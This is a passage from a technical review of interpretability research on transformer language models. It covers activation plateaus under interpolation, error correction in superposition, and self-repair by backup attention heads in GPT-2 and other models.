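GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, enough to show how plateaus develop. The researchers interpolated early in the network and recorded the activations after every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. When they always recorded at the end and interpolated at later and later layers, the curve became smoother. When they moved the interpolation and recording points together, a fixed number of layers apart, plateaus formed even late in the network, though the early layers sharpened them more. All the layers therefore seem to contribute to the plateaus.

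Janiak and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In Qwen2-1.5B, patching after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves that still jumped near the middle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rely on the same effect when they change activations at an early layer and measure at the second-to-last one.

Slight bends in each layer can add up to a sudden change, even if no single layer contains a threshold. Let x be the fraction of the way from A to B that the activation has moved, and suppose each layer changes x to 3x² − 2x³. This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other point between A and B toward the nearer end. A point that starts at 0.25 goes to 0.16 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.01 after three. The slope at the midpoint is only 1.5 for one layer, but slopes multiply when one function feeds into another, so it is 3.4 after three layers and 11.4 after six.

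Measurements in GPT-2 Large follow this pattern. For each MLP, the researchers computed the *Jacobian*, the table of rates at which every output coordinate changes with every input coordinate, and summarised its overall size in one number. This number peaked at the same strength as the jump, and the peak was narrower in later layers. Part of the narrowing occurs because earlier layers have already pushed most of the interpolated points toward one end or the other, leaving few near the boundary. The number also includes changes in many directions that the path never takes, so the rate of change along the path would test the explanation more directly.

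### What freezing the MLPs proves

The researchers froze attention and the MLPs in turn to find out which produces the jump. When they replaced each attention block's output at every strength with its average over all the interpolation steps, the plateaus hardly changed. When they did the same to the MLPs, the plateaus disappeared.

If both the attention and MLP blocks were frozen, every layer would add the same vector at every strength. With linear interpolation, the final residual stream would then be A + α(B − A) plus a constant, so it would change linearly with α. The two freezing results show that the MLPs can produce plateaus when attention outputs are frozen, but attention does not produce them when MLP outputs are frozen.

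These results don't prove that attention plays no part in producing plateaus in the intact model. The frozen value averages outputs from both sides of the jump, so the block may never produce it on a real prompt. If the jump comes at α = 0.8, about four fifths of the averaged outputs come from A's side. Freezing every MLP also damages much of the model's other computation and gives later attention heads unusual inputs, which could explain why they fail to produce a plateau. Repeating the test with each MLP frozen at its output from A's run, and then from B's run, would show whether the choice of constant matters.

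Attention can produce a plateau. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the second token's score minus the first's rises linearly from −6 to 6. After the softmax, the second token's share is 0.2% at the start, 5% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway and 95% at three quarters. A prompt whose last word determines which earlier word to look up might produce such a jump. The freezing experiments used prompt pairs such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", which may not require this lookup.

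The researchers also repeated the basic experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, its normalisation step. The curves were almost identical, so plateaus do not depend on LayerNorm. But its makers built this version from the ordinary model by replacing LayerNorm with a linear operation and then fine-tuning. In the ordinary model, the residual stream vector gets shorter near the jump, which makes LayerNorm more sensitive there. LayerNorm could therefore still contribute to the pattern in models that have it.

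Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, find the same kind of boundary in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They move between pairs of activations from ordinary text along a circle, which keeps the length constant, and measure how fast the output changes. The output changes slowly near each real activation and faster at a barrier between them. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally have no such barrier. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plateaus are therefore specific to the regions where real activations lie, rather than a general property of the residual stream.

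Finlayson and colleagues also name the MLPs as the main cause. This confirmation is only partly independent, because in some experiments they isolated the MLPs by removing all the preceding text except a start marker, which left attention with almost no context to use.

### Do the regions match meanings?

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their six hand-picked pairs of prompts don't show this clearly. "Her" and "him" differ in gender but otherwise mean nearly the same thing, yet they count as dissimilar, while "pages of" and "pages in" count as similar. The paper gives no rule for sorting the pairs. In every dissimilar pair, the two prompts have different top predictions, so the labels may reflect the predicted next token more than the prompts' meaning. The difference between the two groups was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, and Janiak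 and colleagues propose that this is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

They also sorted the 1,000 unrelated pairs by steepest slope in Qwen2-0.5B. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. A slope of 10 means that about a fifth of the total change happens between two neighbouring strengths. They present this as evidence for a link with meaning, but the low-slope pairs have little in common apart from their last token. One such pair matches "hide the city of New York under it, and" with a passage ending "and their multitude, and".

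After one layer, the vector at the last position probably still represents mainly the last token. If two passages both end in "and", A and B would then be nearly the same, and the curve would be straight regardless of the earlier text. Patching after layer 1 is therefore a poor test of meaning. A better test would keep the last token the same, vary the meaning of the earlier text, and patch at a layer where the vector already combines information from both. It would also need to match similar and dissimilar pairs for the distance between A and B, since pairs with similar meanings might otherwise be closer together.

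Finlayson and colleagues provide better evidence that a region can cover many tokens. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they looked at the plane containing the average directions from English to Chinese and from English to Greek. Tokens from each language's documents fell into a separate slow-changing region. When they moved activations along the English–Chinese direction, the model's top prediction was an English token in one region and a Chinese token in the other.

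They found a similar pair of regions for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?" when they moved the activation at the first position of its reply into the refusal region.

In both cases, the researchers chose directions that already separated the two categories, so the experiments don't show how the model would divide the space along other directions. The language of a text also determines the script of the tokens the model reads and predicts. Grouping activations by the model's next output fits these results at least as well as grouping them by meaning, and it also fits the "her" and "him" pair.

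### How exact a patch has to be

If there is a plateau around an activation, a patch can be somewhat wrong and still work. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) measure how wrong it can be in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They ask a model the same school mathematics question twice, once with step-by-step reasoning (a *chain of thought*) and once with instructions to give only the number. They then take the residual stream at one token of the reasoning, insert it at the same layer in the last position of the direct-answer prompt, and let the model continue.

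Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the questions correctly with the direct prompt and 84.6% with step-by-step reasoning. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one of the many possible patches produced the right answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues then tested whether this depended on the content of the patch. On 100 randomly chosen questions, they took about 65,000 patches that had worked and rotated each vector h in a random direction without changing its length:

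h̃ = ‖h‖(c ĥ + √(1 − c²) û)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, ĥ is its direction, and û is a random direction at right angles to ĥ. The cosine similarity c measures how closely the degraded vector's direction matches the original's. The paper writes c as α, but its α = 1 is the exact patch and its α = 0 is a random vector.

| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from the original | 0° | 41° | 60° | 76° | 90° |
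| Distance moved, relative to the vector's length | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Patches that still give the right answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

At a cosine similarity of 0.5 (60°), two thirds of the patches still work, even though the vector has moved by its own length and its random part is larger than what remains of the original. Most of the loss comes at larger angles. Success falls by about 0.4 percentage points per degree over the first 41°, and by about 2.2 points per degree between 60° and 76°. A plateau would produce this pattern, but these figures are averages of right and wrong answers, so they don't show how abruptly any single patch fails.

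The top value is 100% because Mehrafarin and colleagues included only patches that had already worked. Questions with many successful patches also count more than questions with few, and are probably easier. This may explain part of the 20.7% for random vectors, since the model answers some questions correctly without help. Success depends only on the final number, so a degraded patch may lead the model to write quite different reasoning and still succeed by reaching the same answer.

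Random rotations are also a mild kind of error, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction that later layers use. Rotating toward it weakens the original signal without adding much evidence for something else. Moving the same distance toward another real activation could do far more harm, because it would add a coherent signal that competes with the original. The experiment measures tolerance to noise, so the path between the direct-answer activation and the reasoning activation remains untested.

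### What this means for binary tests

The endpoint effect doesn't show whether the change between two prompts was gradual or abrupt, or how far the activation had to move before it happened. A jump at α = 0.2 and one at α = 0.8 have the same endpoint effect, although the first happens after a quarter of the distance.

That distance varies in practice. Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese by adding a multiple of the English–Chinese direction. They compared the best single multiple for all activations with a separate multiple for each activation, chosen to move it to the slowest-changing point of the neighbouring region. Choosing separate multiples raised the share of top predictions in Chinese from 68.1% to 69.1% on English Wikipedia text and from 74.8% to 77.9% on other web text. These modest gains suggest that a fixed strength leaves some activations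 short of the region and moves others past it.

Plateaus can also hide the contribution of a single component, even when a researcher replaces it completely. Fully patching one head moves the residual stream only part of the way from A to B. Suppose five heads each account for a fifth of the difference, and the later layers behave like three of the toy layers above. The share of the full output change then depends on how many heads the researcher patches:

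| Heads fully patched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the full output change | 0.3% | 20% | 80% | 99.7% | 100% |

Testing the heads one at a time gives five effects of 0.3%, which add up to little more than 1%. A researcher could conclude that none of the heads matters, although together they account for the whole change. Denoising has the same problem, because restoring a single head still leaves the stream four fifths of the way to B. Patching the whole stream at intermediate strengths would reveal the plateau and show that a small individual effect is weak evidence that a head doesn't matter.

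## Whether the flat stretches are a sign of error correction

A common explanation for plateaus is that networks have learned to remove small disturbances, because their own way of storing information constantly produces them. The argument has five steps:

1. A network represents more *features* (properties of the input, such as its language or a person's gender) than its activations have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*.
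2. Because of the overlap, an active feature slightly changes the readings of other features. This is *interference*.
3. As the network computes with these features layer after layer, the errors build up unless something suppresses them.
4. A mechanism that suppresses interference should also suppress other small disturbances, including those that a researcher adds. Real activations should therefore sit on plateaus.
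5. The mechanism has to let genuine features through. A disturbance along one feature direction should therefore break the plateau at a smaller size than a disturbance in other directions.

### From overlapping features to plateaus

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates the first two steps in small trained networks, one of which arranges five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Suppose each feature's direction has length 1 and its reading is the dot product of that direction with the activation. Turning on one feature gives a reading of 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and applying a ReLU sets the four false readings to zero and leaves 0.69 for the true one.

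This works only if few features are active at once. If two non-neighbouring features are both active, each has a reading of only 0.19, which the subtraction removes, while the feature between them has a reading of 0.62 and wrongly appears active.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) points out that an ideal decoder can recover sparse features exactly from overlapping directions, and that the worst-case error depends on the overlap only when there is noise. But a transformer layer has to read its features with a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, so it probably falls well short of an ideal decoder.

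Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct a one-layer network that approximately computes the AND of every pair of features, using superposition to save neurons. Suppose x is on and reads 1, while y is off but reads 0.2 because of interference. The AND unit ReLU(x + y − 1) then outputs 0.2 instead of 0 and passes that error to the next layer. For circuits with many layers, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), their guarantee holds for nearly all inputs that keep only a limited number of features active throughout the circuit. Trained networks may compute in superposition differently.

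A simple correction for a feature that should be 0 or 1 is

c(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

It outputs 0 for readings up to 0.25, outputs 1 for readings above 0.75, and rises linearly in between. As x moves from 0 to 1, the output therefore stays flat, rises, then stays flat again.

With the same function, the length a disturbance needs to pass the threshold should depend on its direction. A disturbance along one feature passes when it is longer than 0.25. If it is split evenly between two perpendicular features, its component along each is only 71% of its length, so it has to be 41% longer. A random direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream has a typical component of only 0.036 along any given feature. The largest component among 20,000 features would be about 0.14, so a random disturbance would need to be roughly seven times as long as one along a single feature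 to pass the threshold.

### The first evidence and its baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel tested both predictions in GPT-2 small on ten-token passages, changing the residual stream at the last position after the first layer. To test for plateaus, they disturbed real activations and artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the KL divergence hardly changed until about 40°, whereas it rose almost immediately for an artificial one. KL curves always start flat, so this difference between real and artificial activations is better evidence of error correction than the flat stretch itself. But they accept that the difference may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike its own.

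To test the second prediction, they moved real activations toward other real activations or toward artificial ones. Two real activations should differ in only a few hundred features, so moving from one toward the other should concentrate the disturbance more than moving in a random direction does. The output did change sooner on the way to real activations than on the way to artificial ones.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from an activation *b* toward a target *t* adds a multiple of t − b, which subtracts the original activation as well as adding the target. They therefore tested "mixture" directions, t₁ − t₂, where neither activation is the original. Using about 2 million tokens, they perturbed the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 small and averaged the KL divergence at each distance. Directions that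 subtracted the original changed the output more than mixtures did, and mixtures of real activations had almost the same effect as mixtures of artificial ones.

In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in the result on directions, and that the baseline might explain most of it. The correction doesn't settle why the first experiment found a difference, since both kinds of target involved subtracting the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim also acknowledge that averaging over tokens can hide differences in shape between individual curves. Still, the prediction should have held for mixtures too, because the difference between two real activations is a combination of relatively few features, whichever activation it is added to.

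The choice of baseline also affected findings about *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called *latents*, from a large dictionary. Researchers often treat the latents as candidate features. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed GPT-2's output far more than a random change of the same size did. Most of this excess disappeared when the reconstruction was compared with mixture directions instead, though the result varied by layer. Individual latents had more effect than directions chosen uniformly at random, but whether they also had more effect than mixtures depended on the autoencoder.

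### Activations assembled from candidate features

If the network corrects each feature separately, any sparse combination of features should have a plateau around it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using synthetic activations built from latents. In the simpler version, they replaced each active latent of a real activation with one that is active about as often. In the structured version, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

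They first moved 1,000 real activations toward each kind of target and recorded where the output changed most steeply. The average distance to that point was 20.6 toward other real activations, 21.7 toward structured synthetic ones, 24.8 toward simpler synthetic ones and 26.2 toward random ones. They still computed each direction by subtracting the original activation, so the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified remains. The simpler synthetic activations were also farther from the originals than the structured ones, and measuring steps relative to that distance narrowed the gap between the two.

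The second experiment bears more directly on plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of activation, moved toward a random one, and recorded when the late-layer distance from the undisturbed run passed a fixed threshold. Plateaus were weakest for the simpler synthetic activations, stronger for the structured synthetic ones, and most pronounced for real activations. The autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of the difference.

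This is evidence against independent correction of each latent, but the latents may not be the features the network uses. If they are, the plateau must depend on which features occur together. That would also fit the results of Finlayson and colleagues, who generally found no barriers between artificial activations with realistic statistics.

### One direction against a mixture of two

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a test in June 2026 that compares feature directions with mixtures of them. Like Mehrafarin and colleagues, they rotate an activation by an angle θ without changing its length, but toward a chosen direction instead of a random one. They start from 30 anchor activations, each from the last token of a five-token passage of web text. They rotate the activation at layer 2, measure how far the residual stream at the second-to-last layer moves, and take the median over the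 anchors.

The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which this median passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. Despite its name, the angle is therefore usually closer to the strength at half effect than to the end of the flat stretch.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main candidates for features are 33 *contrastive* directions. Each is the difference in activations between two matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", averaged over at least 30 such pairs. The directions cover 14 concepts, including gender, tense and wealth, as well as ten natural and nine programming languages. Neither activation in the difference is the anchor, which avoids the earlier problem with the baseline. Of the 528 possible pairs of directions, they kept the 318 whose directions overlapped little,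 then made the two directions in each pair exactly perpendicular.

They then rotated the anchors toward mixtures cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, where φ = 0 gives the first direction, 90° gives the second and 45° an even mixture. If the two directions alone break the plateau at angles θ₁ and θ₂, their model for the breaking angle θ of a mixture is

(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

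This is the equation of a *superellipse*, and the exponent p sets its shape. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and a mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone. As p increases, the curve bulges outward, so a mixture must go farther to break the plateau. As p approaches infinity, the curve becomes a rectangle, and the plateau breaks only when the disturbance passes the threshold for one direction or the other, as with the correction function c(x).

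The size of the effect for an even mixture follows from setting θ₁ = θ₂ and φ = 45°. Both terms are then equal, so

2 · (sin θ / (√2 · sin θ₁))ᵖ = 1, which gives sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin θ₁

At p = 2.4, the factor is 1.06. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, the even mixture breaks it at about 32°. The results in Gemma-2-9B were as follows, with the last column calculated from the median p:

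| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra sin θ for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Optimised for a large effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Averages of random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
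| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The last three rows are controls. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The averages of random differences are the strictest control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them like the contrastive directions but from unrelated prompts. The difference between the contrastive directions and this control is the best evidence that the model treats directions with a consistent meaning differently from other directions. The evidence for the optimised directions is weaker, since their interval starts at 2.01 and contains most of the interval for random differences.

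The differences are small, but they don't seem to come from a poor fit. The median distance between the measured points and the fitted curve was below 2% for every type of direction. Contrastive directions also gave a mean p between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation tested, including five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B), later layers, other output measures, and straight-line movement instead of rotation. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

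### Why an exponent of two is not enough

With p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, so a network cannot be more sensitive to every feature than to every mixture. Suppose two perpendicular features have weights of 4 and 1. An even mixture has a weight of 2.5, so the network is more sensitive to it than to the weaker feature. If the weights are equal, the network is equally sensitive to features and mixtures. The residual stream also has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, too few to give each feature in superposition its own weight.

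An exponent above 2 removes this obstacle but does not guarantee that features are more sensitive than mixtures. Suppose one direction breaks the plateau at a size of 1 and another at 0.5. At p = 2.4, their even mixture breaks it at 0.66, so the mixture is still more sensitive than the first direction. At p = 2, it would break it at 0.63. The test detects this 4% difference in the shape of the boundary after allowing for each direction's sensitivity. In the language models, sensitivity varied far more than this. Measured by KL divergence, the largest response to a direction was up to about 70 times the smallest.

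Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that p would be higher for the network's true features, because contrastive directions only approximate them. They support this with a two-layer toy network that removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. In this network, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The lower range is similar to the values in language models.

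The toy network shows that the test can detect error correction. But the network's neurons apply the function tanh³, which is very flat near zero, so they suppress small inputs by design. The similar values of p in language models could have another cause, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the toy model's exact numbers. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p is not enough to identify a feature.

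### Other explanations for the plateaus

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss one alternative, *learned robustness*. Many small changes to a prompt alter the activations slightly without changing what should come next. Training should therefore favour networks whose output stays stable around ordinary activations, with or without superposition. This explains why plateaus appear around real activations but not around artificial ones, which training had no reason to stabilise. It doesn't explain how the network achieves this stability, which could be through error correction.

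The shape of the plateau is only of limited help in choosing between these explanations. In a longer write-up of the Lee and Heimersheim experiments, Lee notes that the late-layer distance grows linearly with the size of a small disturbance. A sharp threshold on every feature would remove small disturbances completely, at least from what later layers compute. But the residual stream also carries the disturbance forward, which alone would produce a linear rise unless a later layer cancelled the disturbance. Measuring the slope would help to separate these cases. If the late-layer distance is smaller than the original disturbance, later layers must be cancelling part of it, whereas a distance of about the same size could mean that the disturbance doesn't affect what they compute.

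The other alternative is that later layers push activations back toward the curved surface where real activations lie (the *activation manifold*), without treating any fixed set of directions as features. This fits the weaker plateaus around synthetic activations, because an arbitrary combination of latents would usually lie off that surface.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that their main result, that p is above 2 for candidate features and about 2 for the controls, doesn't depend on what causes plateaus. The result is good evidence that the network treats some directions differently, but correction toward a surface might produce the same pattern. A contrastive direction leads toward activations from real text, such as text in French, while an average of unrelated differences doesn't lead toward any particular kind of text. If the surface extends along two contrastive directions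 but not between them, later layers would suppress a mixture of the two more than either direction alone.

Comparing pairs of concepts could distinguish the two explanations. Gender and tense combine freely in ordinary text, while Japanese prose and Haskell code rarely appear within a few words of each other. If the network corrects each feature separately, p should be similar for both kinds of pair. A higher p for concepts that rarely occur together would be evidence for correction toward a surface. The 318 pairs already measured may include enough of both kinds to test this without new runs.

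## Partial removal when other components compensate

When a researcher removes a component, other components may compensate. If a head normally raises the logit of "Mary" by 2, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.3, other parts of the network have made up most of the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Self-repair can make complete ablation understate a component's importance, which raises the question of whether partial removal gives a better estimate.

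### Measuring self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require training with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on general text. A head's *direct effect* is what its output directly adds to the logit of the correct next token. They define self-repair after ablating a head as the change in that logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly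 between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after ablation.

Some self-repair happens because a later component was cancelling part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Scaling the head's output by 1 − α lowers the logit by 0.3αx. The response is therefore linear in α and understates the head's direct effect by 70% at every α. Partial removal avoids compensation only if the compensation begins at a larger α than the one used.

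Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a near-linear response of this kind between whole layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, what one layer adds to the residual stream often partly reverses what the previous layer added. They scaled a layer's output from zero to twice its normal size and measured the cosine similarity between the original output and the next layer's contribution. When the output was completely removed, the similarity was positive, most strongly in early layers, so the next layer added some of what was missing. The similarity became steadily more negative as the scale increased. They did not find the reversal in GPT-2, so it probably doesn't explain self-repair in the Mary and John task.

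### Name movers and their backups

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified three *name-mover heads*, which copy the correct name to the output, and eight *backup name movers*, which contribute much more when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group directly contributes to the logit difference before and after setting the three name movers to zero.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
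|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Whole logit difference | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The logit difference fell by only 11% of what the name movers had contributed. Gong and colleagues emphasise the backups, but the total contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more than that of the backups. Final normalisation can't explain that gain by itself, because the total went from negative to positive and rescaling can't change its sign. Part of the gain probably comes from heads that suppress the correct name and have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. One such head repeatedly ranked among the eight heads whose direct contributions changed most.

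Two further tests confirm that the backups matter. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. In the second test, removing only the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 and removing only the backups lowered it by 0.30, but removing both groups, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30. The effects of removing each head alone add up to only 0.67.

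### Finding backups by removing heads together

Tests that change one component at a time would not detect a perfect backup. Gong and colleagues give an example equivalent to the smooth OR unit from earlier, q + b − qb, where q is the signal from the primary component and b is the signal from the backup. When both signals start at 1, changing either one alone has no effect, but reducing q to 1 − α and then removing b lowers the output by α.

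Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, scores each head u by how much its effect grows after the primary heads are gone:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u without the primary heads) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model)

E measures how much the logits change. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift that is the same for every token counts as zero, since it doesn't affect the prediction.

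With the three name movers as the primary heads, a documented backup head scored higher than another randomly chosen head 94.1% of the time. The figure was 60.3% for ranking by ordinary single ablation and 66.5% for the best gradient method on the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 75.8%, so the subtraction accounts for much of the improvement. The ranking that reached 94.1% still had only four of the eight backups among its top eight heads.

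This agreement is partly built in, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five backups from the intact model alone, using attention patterns, copying behaviour and small direct contributions. Their method separated these from other heads 98.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for single ablation. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests covering four types of primary head, the rank correlation between the score and the repair each head provided averaged only 0.12.

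### Scaling the name movers down

Gong and colleagues also ran a graded version, in which they scaled the outputs of all three name movers toward zero by multiplying them by 1 − α. At each value of α, they measured the length of the backups' output vectors relative to their length in the intact model, and the average further loss from ablating one backup.

| α | Logit difference | Share of endpoint effect | Backup output length | Random heads' output length | Further loss from ablating a backup |
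|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.583 | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 2.502 | 36% | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | 63% | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 |
| 0.75 | 2.398 | 82% | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 2.357 | 100% | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.104 |

The backups respond at the first step, and both of their measures rise almost linearly. Random heads hardly change in length, so the response is not a general effect of disturbing the model. The logit difference, however, falls by 0.081 in the first quarter of the removal and by only 0.041 in the last.

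Even extrapolating the steep slope of the first quarter to α = 1 predicts a loss of only 0.32, about 13% of the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52. Partial removal doesn't avoid the compensation here, because the compensation has already begun at low strengths. The joint removals and the freezing test reveal much more of that contribution.

### Why the curve bends

Linear compensation can't produce the bend. If the name movers' contribution falls by dα and other components add back cα, the logit difference is

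M(α) = M(0) − (d − c)α

which is a straight line. Either the loss or the compensation must be nonlinear, or something must bend the curve afterwards.

Final normalisation is an obvious candidate. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream on every token they examined, chosen because the head had a large direct effect there. The resulting rescaling might soften the later losses. To test this, write M = L/D, where L is the logit difference before rescaling and D is the length of the stream relative to the intact run. If every component's output changes linearly with α, L is a straight line. Differentiating L = MD twice then gives

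M″D + 2M′D′ + MD″ = 0

Both M and D are falling, so M′D′ is positive. D″ can't be negative, because the length of a vector moving along a straight line never curves downward. M″ must therefore be negative, so the logit difference falls faster at higher strengths. For example, if the stream shortened steadily by a total of 10% at full removal, half removal would produce 47% of the endpoint effect, compared with the measured 63%.

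If the residual stream also shortens here, final normalisation bends the curve in the opposite direction to the measured bend, so holding its denominator fixed should make that bend stronger. Normalisation before earlier layers could still contribute, because it changes the inputs to the backups and other components. Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation denominators throughout the model, but only with the name movers completely removed, and the backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects. Repeating the sweep with frozen denominators would test both predictions.

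A small nonlinearity in the total compensation would be enough to make the successive drops in logit difference shrink. Each quarter of the removal reduces the name movers' direct contribution by about 0.63, but the logit difference falls by only 0.081, 0.061, 0.043 and 0.041. The rest of the model therefore offsets about 87%, 90%, 93% and 93% of the successive reductions. Raising the offset from 87% to 93% roughly halves the drop in logit difference. These percentages are approximate because the name movers' total contribution of 2.519 comes from the main experiment, where complete removal lowered the logit difference by 0.284 instead of 0.226.

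The nearly linear growth in the length of the backup heads' output doesn't rule this out. The output gets 15% longer, but the heads' direct contribution to the answer roughly triples, so most of that increase must come from a change in the output's direction. The contribution could therefore grow nonlinearly while the length grows linearly. The paper also doesn't report the total contribution of the other 133 heads at intermediate removal strengths, although they provide about half of the compensation at full removal.

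### What a threshold would look like

The curve would look very different if the backups switched on at a threshold. Suppose they did nothing until α = 0.5, then increased steadily to the same final contribution, while everything else changed linearly. The endpoints and the main experiment's figure for the backups give these values:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured logit difference | 2.58 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
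| With a threshold at 0.5 | 2.58 | 2.25 | 1.91 | 2.14 | 2.36 |

If the backups switched on only past some threshold above half removal, the same for every prompt, half removal would do about three times as much damage as complete removal. A test of only zero and complete removal would miss this. The measured curve has no such dip, which is good evidence against a shared threshold. But the curve is an average over prompts, so the backups could still switch on abruptly at a different strength for each one.

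Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 Medium that suggests how a gradual response could arise. When they added a multiple of the head's output back into its input, its direct effect fell in proportion to the multiple. If a later head responded in the same way to earlier heads' output in the residual stream, its direct effect would grow as that output shrank. Rushing and Nanda present this as a speculative explanation and note that some kinds of head don't seem to undergo self-repair at all.

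Removing more heads gives a different curve from removing more of each head. When Gong and colleagues completely removed one, two and then all three name movers, the backups' output length rose to 1.031, 1.082 and 1.150. Each removal added more than the last, even though they started with the head that had the largest individual effect. Scaling down all three heads together added nearly equal amounts at each step.

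The sweep covers one circuit in one small model, with five strengths and one reference value. The paper gives no uncertainty for the individual points, so the last two losses, 0.043 and 0.041, may not really differ. Backup detection also worked when the researchers replaced heads with means or resampled activations instead of zero, but they didn't repeat the sweep with those values.

### Graded damage compared with patients

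Researchers have also compared graded and complete damage by how well each reproduces human errors. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text, and asked it to name pictures from a clinical test. They compared its answers with those of people whose strokes had left them with aphasia, a language impairment. The answers fall into seven categories, including correct names, related words ("corn" for peas), invented words and no response.

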